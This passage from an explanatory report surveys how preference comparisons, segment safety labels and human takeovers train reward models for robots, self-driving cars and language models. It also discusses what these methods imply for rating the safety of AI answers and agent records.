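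The instructions told raters, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Raters of the Atari games were not to worry about how the player had got into its situation. If the character was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play, since the death belonged to an earlier clip. This keeps one mistake from counting against several clips, but the instructions also tell raters not to consider what is about to happen.

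### Equal rewards, unequal endings

A clip can look fine and still leave the robot in a much worse position. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people consider where the robot ends up when they compare clips, and that interpreting their choices with a model based on summed reward therefore leads to errors.

Their simplest example is a task in which a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. Suppose the robot starts five steps away. In one clip, it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, but most people would pick the clip in which the robot gets closer.

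Knox and colleagues propose using regret instead, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (R + V_{\text{end}})$$

where $R$ is the summed reward in the clip, $V_{\text{start}}$ is the best total the robot could still have earned from where the clip starts, and $V_{\text{end}}$ is the best total it can still earn from where the clip ends. A clip with no mistakes has a regret of 0.

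The paper's other example compares two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding toward the wall when its clip ends, just before the crash. The other is about to crash when its clip begins, but escapes with a scrape. The table shows calculations for both examples, using invented penalties of 100 for a crash and 1 for a scrape.

| Clip | Summed reward | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
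|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves two steps toward the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Robot moves two steps away | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |
| Car speeds toward the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

To predict a choice from regret, the same formula replaces each clip's summed reward with the negative of its regret. The robot that approaches its goal then has a 98% chance of being preferred, up from 50%. In the car example, summed reward gives the car about to crash a 73% chance of being preferred, because the other car's scrape is the only bad event in either clip. With regret, the car that escapes is almost certain to be preferred.

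The backup agent that overlooked the exception for one client's files poses the same problem. A clip that ends just after it writes "delete all backups over 90 days old" in its notes shows no damage, but the agent is now on course to delete that client's files. A rater who judges only what has happened so far may prefer this clip to one in which another agent makes a small mistake and fixes it.

Regret can also separate a bad decision from a lucky result. When chance is involved, Knox and colleagues score an action by its average result, so buying a lottery ticket remains a bad decision even if the ticket wins. A robot that swings a knife just past someone's hand would likewise be marked down. The researchers suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and the rating interface influence which they choose. The instructions for a safety rating should therefore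 specify which to judge.

#### How people chose

Knox and colleagues built a game to find out which model fits real choices better. In the game, a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid to make a delivery. Each move usually costs money. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either one ends the trip. Online workers learned the rules, practiced on the map, and compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

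Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, with an average error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. In probability terms, the regret model typically gave about a 57% chance to the choice people made, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing. People's choices were therefore still hard to predict, though some of the error was unavoidable because they could also answer that the clips were equally good.

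A more direct test supports the idea that endings matter. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

The researchers then used the comparisons to train virtual drivers. With enough data, both models produced nearly perfect driving, but the regret model needed fewer comparisons to do so reliably. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons only to improve the summed-reward model's results, because without them its drivers did worse than ones that moved at random.

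The game suited this kind of judgment because participants knew the map and the penalty for each mistake. The regret model assumes that raters can recognize a good decision, but a rater who sees only ten steps of a 150-step agent record may not know which mistakes the agent can still undo.

#### Comparisons have no zero point

Summed reward has another weakness, which more careful rating can't fix. Suppose someone adds 2 points to the reward for every step in the first example. Both clips go from −2 to +2, and the predicted chance stays at 50%. Adding the same amount to every step never changes the prediction for two clips of equal length, so raters' choices can't distinguish between the two sets of rewards. But if reaching the goal ends the attempt, a robot that would have hurried there to stop losing points will now stay away to keep gaining them. Christiano and colleagues avoided this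 problem by removing early endings, so that a robot couldn't earn more by making an attempt last longer.

In safety grading, comparisons can rank clips without showing whether any of them is safe. If a rater prefers clip A to clip B, both may be safe, or both may be dangerous. A team that needs to know whether a clip is safe therefore also needs some direct labels, such as the safe-or-unsafe labels that researchers put on stretches of driving.

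Knox and colleagues prove that regret doesn't have this weakness. Unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model are enough to recover a reward that leads to the same best behavior as the true one. In practice, regret is harder to use because calculating it requires an estimate of the best possible result from every position. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler and much research already builds on it.

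*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that if people choose by regret and a team fits a summed-reward model anyway, the learned numbers measure how much worse each action is than the best available one. A developer would be wrong to read such a number as the amount of harm done in a clip.

### Choosing what to imitate

Robots can also learn through behavioral cloning, in which a person controls the robot through a task and the robot learns to do what the person did in each situation. This is harder for people than comparing clips, because they have to perform the task themselves. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combines the two methods, starting with imitation and then using clip comparisons to improve on it.

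A robot that copies every demonstration will also copy its teachers' mistakes. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) points out that even experts can find it hard to tell which demonstrations are unreliable. For example, a person might easily pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but the spoon may slip when a robot copies that grip.

*Learning to Discern* (Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses segment comparisons to choose which demonstrations a robot should copy. The main test used 300 demonstrations of fitting a square nut onto a peg, 50 from each of six people. Each demonstration was already labeled good, okay or bad. The researchers cut the demonstrations into segments and trained a model to score segments from better demonstrations above segments from worse ones. No one compared the segments by hand; each segment inherited the label of its demonstration, so a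 good movement in a bad demonstration counted as bad.

To grade a new demonstration, the model scores its segments and calculates the share that look good. The robot then copies the demonstrations with the highest shares. In the hardest test, the researchers trained the model on some people's demonstrations and had it pick the best 50 of 150 from people it had never seen:

| How the 50 were chosen | Good | Okay | Bad | Robot's success rate |
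|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 18 | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| Segment comparisons alone | 27 | 20 | 3 | 38% |
| Full method | 39 | 8 | 3 | 44% |
| Using the true labels | 50 | 0 | 0 | 46% |

The same movement can be right at one stage of a task and wrong at another, so the full method also gives the model each moment's position in the demonstration as context. This did more than the researchers' other two additions to separate the scores of good, okay and bad demonstrations. But knowing that a segment comes 70% of the way through a task doesn't show what happened before it.

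For safety, the number of bad demonstrations let through matters more than the number of good ones, and both the full method and segment comparisons alone let through three bad ones. Ranking by the share of good segments is also a form of averaging, so one dangerous grasp may barely lower a demonstration's rank.

The researchers also tried the method with real robots. On a block-stacking task, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts with the chosen demonstrations and 50% with random ones. There were only ten trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

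Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method still keeps or discards whole demonstrations, although a poor one may contain useful parts. That can waste a lot of data. If each segment independently has a 90% chance of being good, only 35% of ten-segment demonstrations are good throughout, so a team that kept only those would discard nearly two-thirds of its demonstrations.

Other methods select or sort the segments by quality. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Utilization of Mixed-Quality Demonstrations in Robotic Manipulation*, propose a system called Select Segments to Imitate, which selects and improves segments from demonstrations of uneven quality. *Skill Disentanglement for Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* starts from a small set of clean demonstrations and a large set of flawed ones. The paper criticizes the common assumption that a demonstration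 is equally good throughout, and its method sorts short pieces of behavior into skills of different quality.

Selecting segments raises the problem of context dependence again. If someone demonstrating a task fumbles a grasp and then recovers well, the recovery is worth copying, because the robot will sometimes fumble too. But a rater who sees only the recovery may find it strange. A grasp can also look fine but cause the robot to drop the object ten seconds later.

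### Comparing whole attempts on several questions

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) went back to showing raters whole attempts. They argue that clips from different stages of a task are hard to compare. If a robot is setting a table, for example, one clip might show it putting down a plate and another might show it reaching for a cup.

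Whole attempts are hard to compare for a different reason. In one of the team's tasks, a robot had to move a piece of toast to a plate with a spatula. If it used its gripper instead in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and used the spatula but dropped the toast in another, it isn't clear which attempt would be better overall. The researchers therefore asked raters to compare the two attempts on separate questions, such as speed, smoothness and hygiene. In the toast task, raters could write their own questions. They used 41 labels and made about five judgments for each of 295 pairs of attempts.

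The reward model takes one of these questions and scores the attempt at each moment, based on everything the robot has done up to that point. The score for the whole attempt is the sum of these scores. A model that sees only a short clip can't take earlier events into account.

Across four tasks with a real robot, the new method succeeded 75% of the time on average. Robots trained on a single "which is better overall?" question succeeded 34% of the time, even when raters compared more pairs to give a similar number of judgments. The toast task had one of the largest gaps, with success rates of 70% and 10%. In a simulated task of putting two objects away, the rates were 84% and 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

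These results support asking separate questions, but they don't show that comparing whole attempts works better than comparing clips. The single-question robots also learned from comparisons of whole attempts, and no raters answered the separate questions about clips. In one example, the rewards for placing each plate, the cup and the cutlery rise at about the time the robot places them. This suggests that a model can learn when things happened in an attempt from judgments of the whole attempt, but it is only one example.

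Raters watched each pair of videos once and answered several questions about it, so each judgment took a little over half as long as it did with the single question. A pair with five questions would still take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one.

For safety rating, the main benefit of having raters judge speed and danger separately is that speed can't make up for danger. But a team that wants to measure agreement needs to keep the questions the same. When raters write their own, one may judge hygiene and another speed, so their answers can't be compared. The questions can also change over time. As the robot got better at folding shorts, raters shifted their attention from whether it had made each fold to whether there were wrinkles.

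Torne and colleagues train the robot on good and bad attempts together, and tell it how each attempt scored on every question. Afterwards, a user asks for high scores. This makes the robot adjustable, but the robot has also learned what low-scoring behavior looks like. If one of the questions is about safety, a developer should prevent users from asking for a low score on it.

### Preferences from human takeovers

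When an operator sees a robot going wrong and takes control, they are judging a short stretch of its behavior. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns these takeovers into comparisons. It pairs ten steps of the operator's movements, about a third of a second, with ten steps that the robot's existing control software generates from the same starting point. The operator's version automatically counts as preferred.

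A model trained on these pairs then nudges the robot's movements as it works, without changing the original software. The researchers tested it on plugging in Ethernet, USB and SATA connectors and a charger, with 50 trials of each:

| How the robot was trained | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original software | 69% |
| Pass-or-fail labels on whole attempts | 76% |
| Copying the operators' takeovers | 84.5% |
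| Comparing takeovers with the robot's own plans | 90.5% |

The comparisons came from 50 attempts per task, and a human controlled the robot for only two to five seconds in each. Even with ten attempts per task, the success rate was 78.5%.

The gap between 76% and 90.5% suggests that a robot can learn more from judgments about short stretches than from a verdict on the whole attempt, which Tang and colleagues offer as a possible explanation. But the two methods also learned from different recordings, and only the comparisons included examples of people correcting the robot at the moment it went wrong. Learning from comparisons produced 12 more successes in 200 trials than copying the takeovers did, a difference not quite large enough to rule out chance by the usual standard.

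Starting both versions from the same point removes part of the problem that Knox and colleagues describe, because neither begins in a better position. But the two can still end in different positions, and nobody sees where the robot's version would have ended because the robot never carries it out. The label is based on the assumption that the operator's movements were better. The operator can also react to what happens during the ten steps, while the robot's plan depends only on what it saw at the start. Tang and colleagues warn that longer stretches may therefore give noisier comparisons.

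Another risk is that a model could learn to recognize human movement rather than good movement, because the preferred movements always come from a person and the rejected ones from the robot. The researchers suspect something like this happened when they let the model look for patterns across all ten steps, although they didn't confirm the cause. The success rate fell to 77%, and returned to 90.5% when the model scored each step separately. A safety team could create the same problem by always pairing an expert's corrected text with a model's draft, because the reward model might learn the expert's style instead of what made the draft unsafe.

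The comparisons were also not enough by themselves. The researchers had to limit how strongly the model could push the robot and use full expert demonstrations to teach the model not to interfere with routine movements. Without both safeguards, the robot was unstable at the normal strength and did no better than the original software at a lower strength.

*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses software instead of people to compare clips. The software measures how far a robot has progressed through a task by matching its camera images to a few expert demonstrations, then marks the clip with more progress as the better one.

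Luu and colleagues found that adding up a clip's progress scores at every moment gives misleading results. Suppose one clip takes the robot from 80% to 82% of the way through a task, and another takes it from 10% to 40%. The first has higher scores throughout only because it comes later in the task. They therefore subtract the score just before a clip from the score at its end, which gives 2 points for the first and 30 for the second. This difference is close to the change in position that influenced people's choices in the delivery game. It measures progress rather than safety, so a robot that broke a glass while finishing its task could still win the comparison.

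## Segment ratings and takeovers in learning to drive

Comparing two clips can't show whether either one is safe, so some driving researchers ask evaluators to judge each stretch of behavior directly. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) is the closest parallel to segment-level safety rating. An evaluator watches a simulated car's whole attempt at a task. Software then cuts the attempt into equal segments, and the evaluator labels each one safe or unsafe.

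The car gets two scores, a reward and a cost. The reward, for things like arriving quickly, is easy to write as a formula. The cost counts unsafe moments and is much harder to write, because the formula would have to cover risky overtaking, aggressive lane changes and the position of every other vehicle. The software therefore learns the cost from the evaluator's labels, and training aims to maximize the reward while keeping the cost under a fixed limit.

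Evaluators must label a stretch unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expected labels to be less consistent if evaluators counted the unsafe moments or used their own judgment.

### From a stretch to its moments

An "unsafe" label on a long stretch of driving doesn't show which moment was unsafe. A model could in principle learn from such labels by multiplying the chances that each moment is safe to get the chance that the whole stretch is safe. But this product shrinks quickly as the stretch gets longer. If each of 500 moments has a 99% chance of being safe, the whole stretch has only a 0.7% chance. When the researchers trained a model this way, the learning signal either vanished or exploded.

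They instead copy the label of a stretch to every moment in it and train a model on the copies. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, a "safe" label is correct for every moment. An "unsafe" label is correct for at least one moment and may be wrong for all the others. The model separates them by how often each kind of moment appears under each label. If it appears $g$ times in safe stretches and $b$ times in unsafe ones, the estimated chance that it is safe is

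$$\frac{g}{g+b}$$

and the model flags it if the estimate is below one half.

Suppose cars often slow down behind a bus just before recklessly trying to pass it. Slowing down is safe, but if it appears 40 times in safe stretches and 60 times in unsafe ones, its estimate is 0.4 and the model flags it. The reckless pass never appears in a safe stretch, so its estimate is 0.

The added errors may therefore make the model flag safe moments, but they don't make it miss unsafe ones. Only stretches one moment long are certain to add no false flags. Chirra and colleagues prove that a car that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within it on the true cost. The proof assumes feedback on every situation from an evaluator who never overlooks danger, so it wouldn't hold for a person who misses a near collision.

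False flags can also be hard to remove. Once the car avoids a situation the model has wrongly flagged, the evaluator gets no new chances to label it safe. When the model fails to flag an unsafe situation, the mistake tends to get corrected, because the car keeps entering the situation and collecting "unsafe" labels. The researchers suggest this is one reason cars became too cautious when the software kept only recent labels.

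### Choosing what to rate, and how long it should be

To save the evaluator's time, the software groups similar situations and requests labels only when an attempt contains enough situations from new groups. Requests become rarer as the car encounters fewer new situations. In a comparison with about 2,000 rated attempts per method, this worked better than choosing attempts at random or choosing those with the highest model uncertainty. But a safety team couldn't rely on novelty alone, because the fever answer resembles thousands of ordinary answers about fevers and its error is a single familiar phrase.

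The driving tests used three simulated highway tasks: getting around a blocked road, changing lanes, and overtaking a slow car with traffic coming the other way. Cars trained on the learned cost broke the safety rules about as rarely as cars trained on the true cost and much less often than cars trained on reward alone.

A script that knew the true cost, rather than a person, rated the driving, and each "stretch" was a single moment. The untrained car drove so badly that nearly every longer stretch would have been unsafe, leaving the model nothing to learn from. Depending on the task, the script labelled about 2,900 to 6,200 attempts of up to 100 moments each. At two seconds per label, even the smallest of these sets could take a person 160 hours.

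Labelling long stretches did work in seven simpler tasks, where one label covered an entire attempt of 500 or 1,000 moments. In one of them, a simulated car had to drive in a circle without crossing either of two boundaries. After about 1,060 labelled attempts, the car was out of bounds only 0.5% of the time.

The best length therefore depends on how common unsafe moments are. If each moment has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, a 100-moment stretch has a 99% chance of containing at least one unsafe moment, so its label is almost always "unsafe". A 13-moment stretch has a 49% chance. A yes-or-no label is most informative when both answers are about equally likely, so evaluators could start with short stretches and move to longer ones as the driving improves. In most AI answers, by contrast, unsafe segments are so rare that the average segment rating adds very little information.

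The method in *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) learns from pairs of segments labelled by which one is safer, then uses safe-or-unsafe labels on whole attempts for calibration. The whole-attempt labels provide the absolute reference point that comparisons lack, but software again provided all the labels.

### How much splitting can speed up learning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) work out mathematically how the number of segments affects learning. They divide an attempt of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments. The reward for one step is at most $r_{\max}$ in size, so the total for a segment is at most $H r_{\max}/m$ in size. They measure how much less reward the learner earns while learning than it would with the best possible behavior.

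With thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, their upper bound on the lost reward contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

If $H r_{\max}$ is 20, the factor falls steeply at first:

| Segments | Largest possible total per segment | Factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 10 | 148 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.6 |

The reason is that a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a drive was good or very good. The theory assumes that the chance of a thumbs-up rises with a segment's total reward along an S-shaped curve, the same one used for clip comparisons. The curve is steep near zero and almost flat at the ends. Suppose one drive has a total reward of 20 and another has 15. If raters judged each drive as a whole, the better one would get a thumbs-down once in 485 million ratings and the worse one once in 3.3 million, so they would approve both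 almost every time. If each drive is divided into five equal segments, the rewards are 4 and 3 per segment, and the chance of a thumbs-down on a segment is 1.8% for the better drive and 4.7% for the worse one. A few hundred ratings would begin to show the difference.

Du and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no learning method can avoid a factor of nearly this size. These worst-case limits don't predict how much faster a real car would learn. Each extra segment requires another rating, so going from 10 segments to 20 doubles the work but lowers the factor only from 2.7 to 1.6.

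More segments help very little when raters instead give each segment a score equal to its total reward, plus some random error. The learner needs to know which way of driving earns the highest total, and adding up five scores, each for a fifth of the drive, gives the same total, with the same error, as one score for the whole drive. In simulations with 100-step attempts, where software again generated the feedback, lost reward fell rapidly with more segments under thumbs-up feedback but hardly changed under segment reward scores.

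The theory assumes that raters judge each segment by its own reward. It doesn't cover a rater who marks a segment down for leaving the car in a bad position, as people seem to do when comparing clips, or one who needs to see segment 4 to judge segment 9. It therefore describes what splitting can gain when segments are self-contained, but not what it can lose when they aren't. The theory also adds up the rewards within a segment, as clip comparisons do, whereas under Chirra and colleagues' rule good moments can't outweigh a near collision.

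### Learning from takeovers

A person who takes the wheel from a self-driving car is judging its driving, just as an operator who takes control of a robot is judging its actions. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) also apply that judgment to situations that did not occur.

The driving simulator shows where the car will go over the next second (ten steps) if it keeps taking its current action. If the path leads to a crash, the person steers with a gamepad. The software records the person's action and treats it as better than the car's at each of the next few predicted positions as well.

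Suppose the car is drifting toward a parked truck and the person steers left. The software records that steering left is better than drifting, both at the car's current position and at, say, four predicted positions closer to the truck. The car never reached those positions because the person intervened, so a system that learned by copying the person's driving would have no examples from the most dangerous positions.

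The number of predicted positions is called the preference horizon. If it is too short, the software learns little about the danger ahead, but if it is too long, the correction may no longer be right. For example, a gentle turn that avoids the truck now may be useless once the car is almost touching it. Four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best for driving, and performance eventually declined with longer horizons.

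Five students with driving licenses took part. After 10,000 training steps, the car succeeded in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best earlier method and 95% for the human driver. The person had controlled the car for 2,900 of those steps, compared with 4,900 under the earlier method. All the driving was simulated, and Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the right correction.

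Further tests, in which software played the human driver, show which parts of the method matter:

| What the car learned from | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Corrections, plus preferences at predicted positions | 81% |
| Corrections alone | 42% |
| Copying the correction at predicted positions | 36% |
| Preferences at predicted positions alone | 4% |

The third row suggests that a correction is only partly valid a few steps later. It was useful as evidence that the car's own action was worse, but not as an example to copy.

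#### Takeovers on real roads

Drivers on real roads often take over too late, or when the car was doing nothing wrong. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 recordings of takeovers from vehicles in three Chinese cities. A car trained to copy these drivers would learn to react late as well.

The researchers count the six seconds before each takeover as a bad example. To create better examples, they move the driver's correction between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier and add variations on the car's own plans. A scoring model ranks the options, and the best one replaces the recorded driving only if it scores clearly higher. It did so in about 34% of the pre-takeover moments they checked.

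The researchers tested the retrained driving systems on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from real recordings. The original system succeeded in 70.9% of them, a version that copied the drivers in 75.3%, and the new version in 81.6%. The other vehicles in these scenes followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the tests don't show how traffic would have reacted.

Labelling six seconds of driving as bad because of what came next can mark good driving as bad, just as copying an "unsafe" label to every moment in a stretch can mark safe moments as unsafe. The rule for replacing a recording limits the harm from this. When the researchers loosened the rule, replacements rose to 78% and success fell by two percentage points.

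*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) avoids late reactions by having software take over. In the simulator, an expert program with access to the exact position of everything takes control for two seconds when it predicts a collision, or when its steering differs from the car's by more than a set amount. The second trigger detects disagreement, which isn't always dangerous. Counting every user edit to an AI answer as a safety flag would be the same mistake.

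### Waymo's rater scores

The self-driving company Waymo has people score several things the car could do next. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of rare situations such as animals on the road or a cyclist losing control.

Raters watch the entire recording, then choose the critical moment when the car has to make a decision and write down why they chose it. A model proposes up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds, and software narrows these to a small, varied set, usually fewer than 12. Raters pick three to score, including at least one good one. They can see what other road users did next, so they judge with hindsight.

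Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when a path has several faults. The best path for each recording must score at least 6, the minimum for a path that Xu and colleagues regard as safe and feasible.

These weights would work poorly for a safety grade. Under the published rules, a path whose only fault is a collision would score 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress, and no fault is an automatic fail. Xu and colleagues don't report how well raters agreed.

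#### Scoring a new plan

The rater feedback score measures how closely a driving system's plan matches the rated paths, three and five seconds ahead. Each path has a rectangular zone around it. At speeds of about 40 km/h or more, the zone extends 1 meter to each side and 4 meters forward and back at three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 meters at five seconds. A plan inside the zone gets the path's full rating, $s$. Outside it, the score is

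$$s \times 0.1^{\,d-1}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the path divided by the size of the zone in that direction, using whichever direction gives the larger result. The system takes the best match among the three paths at each time, averages the two results, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

Suppose a plan is 1.5 meters to the side of a path rated 9, and the other two paths are far away. At three seconds, $d$ is 1.5, so the score is 9 × 0.1^0.5, or 2.8. At five seconds, the plan is inside the zone and scores 9, so the average of the two scores is 5.9.

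Unlike distance from the car's original path, the rater feedback score allows for more than one good way to handle a situation. Among 19 systems, the two measures were only mildly correlated. But the score has weaknesses as a measure of safety. A plan that matches a path rated 1 gets a 4, the same as a sensible plan that no rater considered. A plan can also get full marks while passing up to 1.8 meters closer to a cyclist than the path raters approved.

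The overall score is the average across eleven types of situation. The best published score has risen from 7.99 in 2025 to 8.135 in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). Averages hide the hard cases here too. One version of the system in *DriveMA* (2026) scored 8.06 overall but 7.25 on a set of hand-picked difficult scenes. The car also never drives the planned path, so the score doesn't show whether it could recover from a small error. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that such ratings depend on the instructions and how the scenario is framed, and that systems trained for a benchmark score may overfit to its thresholds.

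### What carries over to text

Waymo's rating procedure would suit agent records well. A team could stop the backup agent's record just before step 37, where the agent moves Hartley's files to the trash, and have raters score three possible next actions: deleting all the old backups, leaving out Hartley's, or asking the user. Raters would judge the decision in full context, and their scores would show what the agent should have done. Someone still has to find the critical moment, and raters often disagree about where it is in long records.

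The automatic scoring wouldn't carry over to text. Two driving paths half a meter apart are usually about equally safe, but "delete everything except Hartley's backups" and "delete everything, including Hartley's backups" differ by only one word, so a text-similarity measure could give the dangerous one nearly full marks.

A related problem is that the driving methods rely on physical time. A car's situation changes gradually, so a correction can still apply 0.4 seconds later, and simple physics can predict where the car will be. Cai and colleagues' method worked almost as well with a predictor that assumed all other traffic was standing still. Answers and agent actions have no natural equivalent of those 0.4 seconds, because the next sentence of an answer can change the subject entirely and an agent's next step can turn a harmless plan into a deletion.

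Driving researchers can also look for the cause of a problem in the few seconds before it, but an agent's mistake may come much earlier. If a user stopped the backup agent at step 37, marking the previous six steps as bad would wrongly include steps 31 to 36 and miss step 14, where the agent forgot the exception.

Finally, almost anyone can see a collision, and a simulator can detect one without a rater. Raters of text, however, have to predict the harm from the words alone. A wrong dose looks like any other number, and the child may take it hours after the conversation ends.

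## Training language models on segment ratings

Developers of language models usually have raters compare complete responses rather than short passages, so the reward model gives one number at the end of each response. Some researchers had already trained models on human ratings of individual reasoning steps. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested rewards based on human ratings of the sentences and phrases in ordinary written answers.

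### What the raters marked

The trial used questions with more than one reasonable interpretation, each with passages that contained the answer. A small language model wrote one response to each of about 3,350 questions. The responses were short, judging by the human-written answers to the same questions, which averaged about 65 words. Fifteen crowd workers, chosen through a qualification test, marked spans that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and spans that were false or unsupported by the passages. They also judged whether the whole response left out information.

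Pairs of workers independently marked 300 of the responses. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the researchers converted the marks into yes-or-no labels for fixed units and trained a reward model for each kind of error:

| Error | Unit | Workers agreed | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, cut at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% |
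| False or unsupported | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85% | 70.9% (choosing between two responses) |

The agreement figures aren't corrected for chance. In the training data, about half of the sentence parts had an error, and workers rated 75% of responses incomplete. If the 300 responses had a similar mix, kappa would be about 0.66 for relevance, about 0.60 for completeness, and no higher than about 0.8 for facts.

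The same workers also compared whole responses. Each task took about six minutes per question, so Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback takes no longer to collect. But in those six minutes, a worker either marked one response in detail or compared four. The workers agreed more about each kind of error than about which response was better. A reward model trained on their overall preferences picked the preferred response only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

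### From marks to rewards

Training gives the language model a reward at each token $t$:

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P(t)}{P_{\text{start}}(t)}$$

Here $k$ is the kind of error and $R_k(j)$ is the score that the reward model for that kind of error gives segment $j$. The language model receives the score only at the segment's last token, $T_j^k$. For relevance and facts, the score is +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for one with an error. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term compares the token's current probability under the language model with its probability before training, which discourages the model from drifting into unnatural text.

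In the paper's example, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model wrongly writes that it takes longer, then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence scores 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for facts, which adds up to −0.2. The second scores 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 because the response is complete, which adds up to 1.1. The response therefore scores 0.9 overall, although its direct answer to the question is wrong.

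That total would have the same fault as an average if it were used as a safety grade. The separate rewards work better for training, because the −0.2 comes right after the false sentence and the 1.1 after the true one. A single reward of 0.9 at the end would have encouraged both sentences.

### Results on the questions

Workers found fewer errors of both kinds in responses from the model trained on segment rewards than in those from a model trained on overall preferences. On 200 test questions, they judged the segment-trained model's response more complete 19.5% of the time and less complete 9.5%. It also made fewer factual errors than a model trained on human-written answers, which take about 15 minutes each to write.

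When workers chose the better response overall, the model trained on segment rewards won 61 comparisons (30.5%), lost 49 (24.5%) and tied the rest. The difference could easily be chance, but the result is still good because the other model had trained on exactly this kind of overall judgment.

The three rewards also conflicted. Without the relevance reward, responses grew about 76% longer because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual reward, the model answered directly and made things up. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened responses by about a third, but it also lowered the share of sentences that the factual reward model classified as error-free from 86% to 76%.

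A safety team could run into the same conflict. In the fever answer, a rater might mark the exception for babies under three months as irrelevant because the parent didn't mention a baby. A model trained on many such marks could learn to leave out warnings. Scoring the whole response for completeness gives some protection if that score is weighted heavily enough.

### Why the timing of a reward matters

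In a separate experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues had the older model GPT-2 continue sentences that tend to provoke offensive text. The reward came from Perspective, an automatic classifier trained on millions of human-labelled examples to score toxicity from 0 to 1. No people rated the outputs. Outputs were limited to 48 tokens, so most could have contained only a few sentences.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
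|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward for the whole output | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the worst of four attempts at each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

For each sentence, the classifier scored the toxicity of all the text up to and including that sentence, rather than the sentence alone. The reward for sentence $j$ was the decrease in toxicity, $S_{j-1} - S_j$, where $S_j$ is the score through sentence $j$.

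Suppose toxicity is 0 before the model writes anything, then 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4 after its three sentences. The rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.2, which add up to −0.4. They always add up this simply, because every score in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$(S_0 - S_1) + (S_1 - S_2) + \dots + (S_{n-1} - S_n) = S_0 - S_n$$

The whole-output reward was $1 - S_n$, or 0.6 in this example. The two totals differ by $1 - S_0$, which is constant for a given prompt, so they always rank outputs in the same order. The advantage of sentence rewards is that the model gets the −0.5 immediately after the offensive sentence. With only a final score, it would need many attempts to learn which sentence lowered the score. Consistent with this, toxicity fell faster during training with sentence rewards.

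The size of the gain is less certain because the two versions used different settings. The researchers tuned each version separately, aiming for similar fluency, and the penalty for departing from the original model ended up three times as strong in the whole-output version. They found that a stronger penalty leaves more toxicity, so the settings may account for part of the gap between 0.130 and 0.081.

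This reward scores each sentence together with everything before it, which is useful for safety. A good classifier would not penalize the fever answer through segment 4, but would lower its score sharply at segment 9, when the adult dose becomes a child's dose. Segment 9 would receive the whole penalty, even though changing segment 4 would also have removed the danger.

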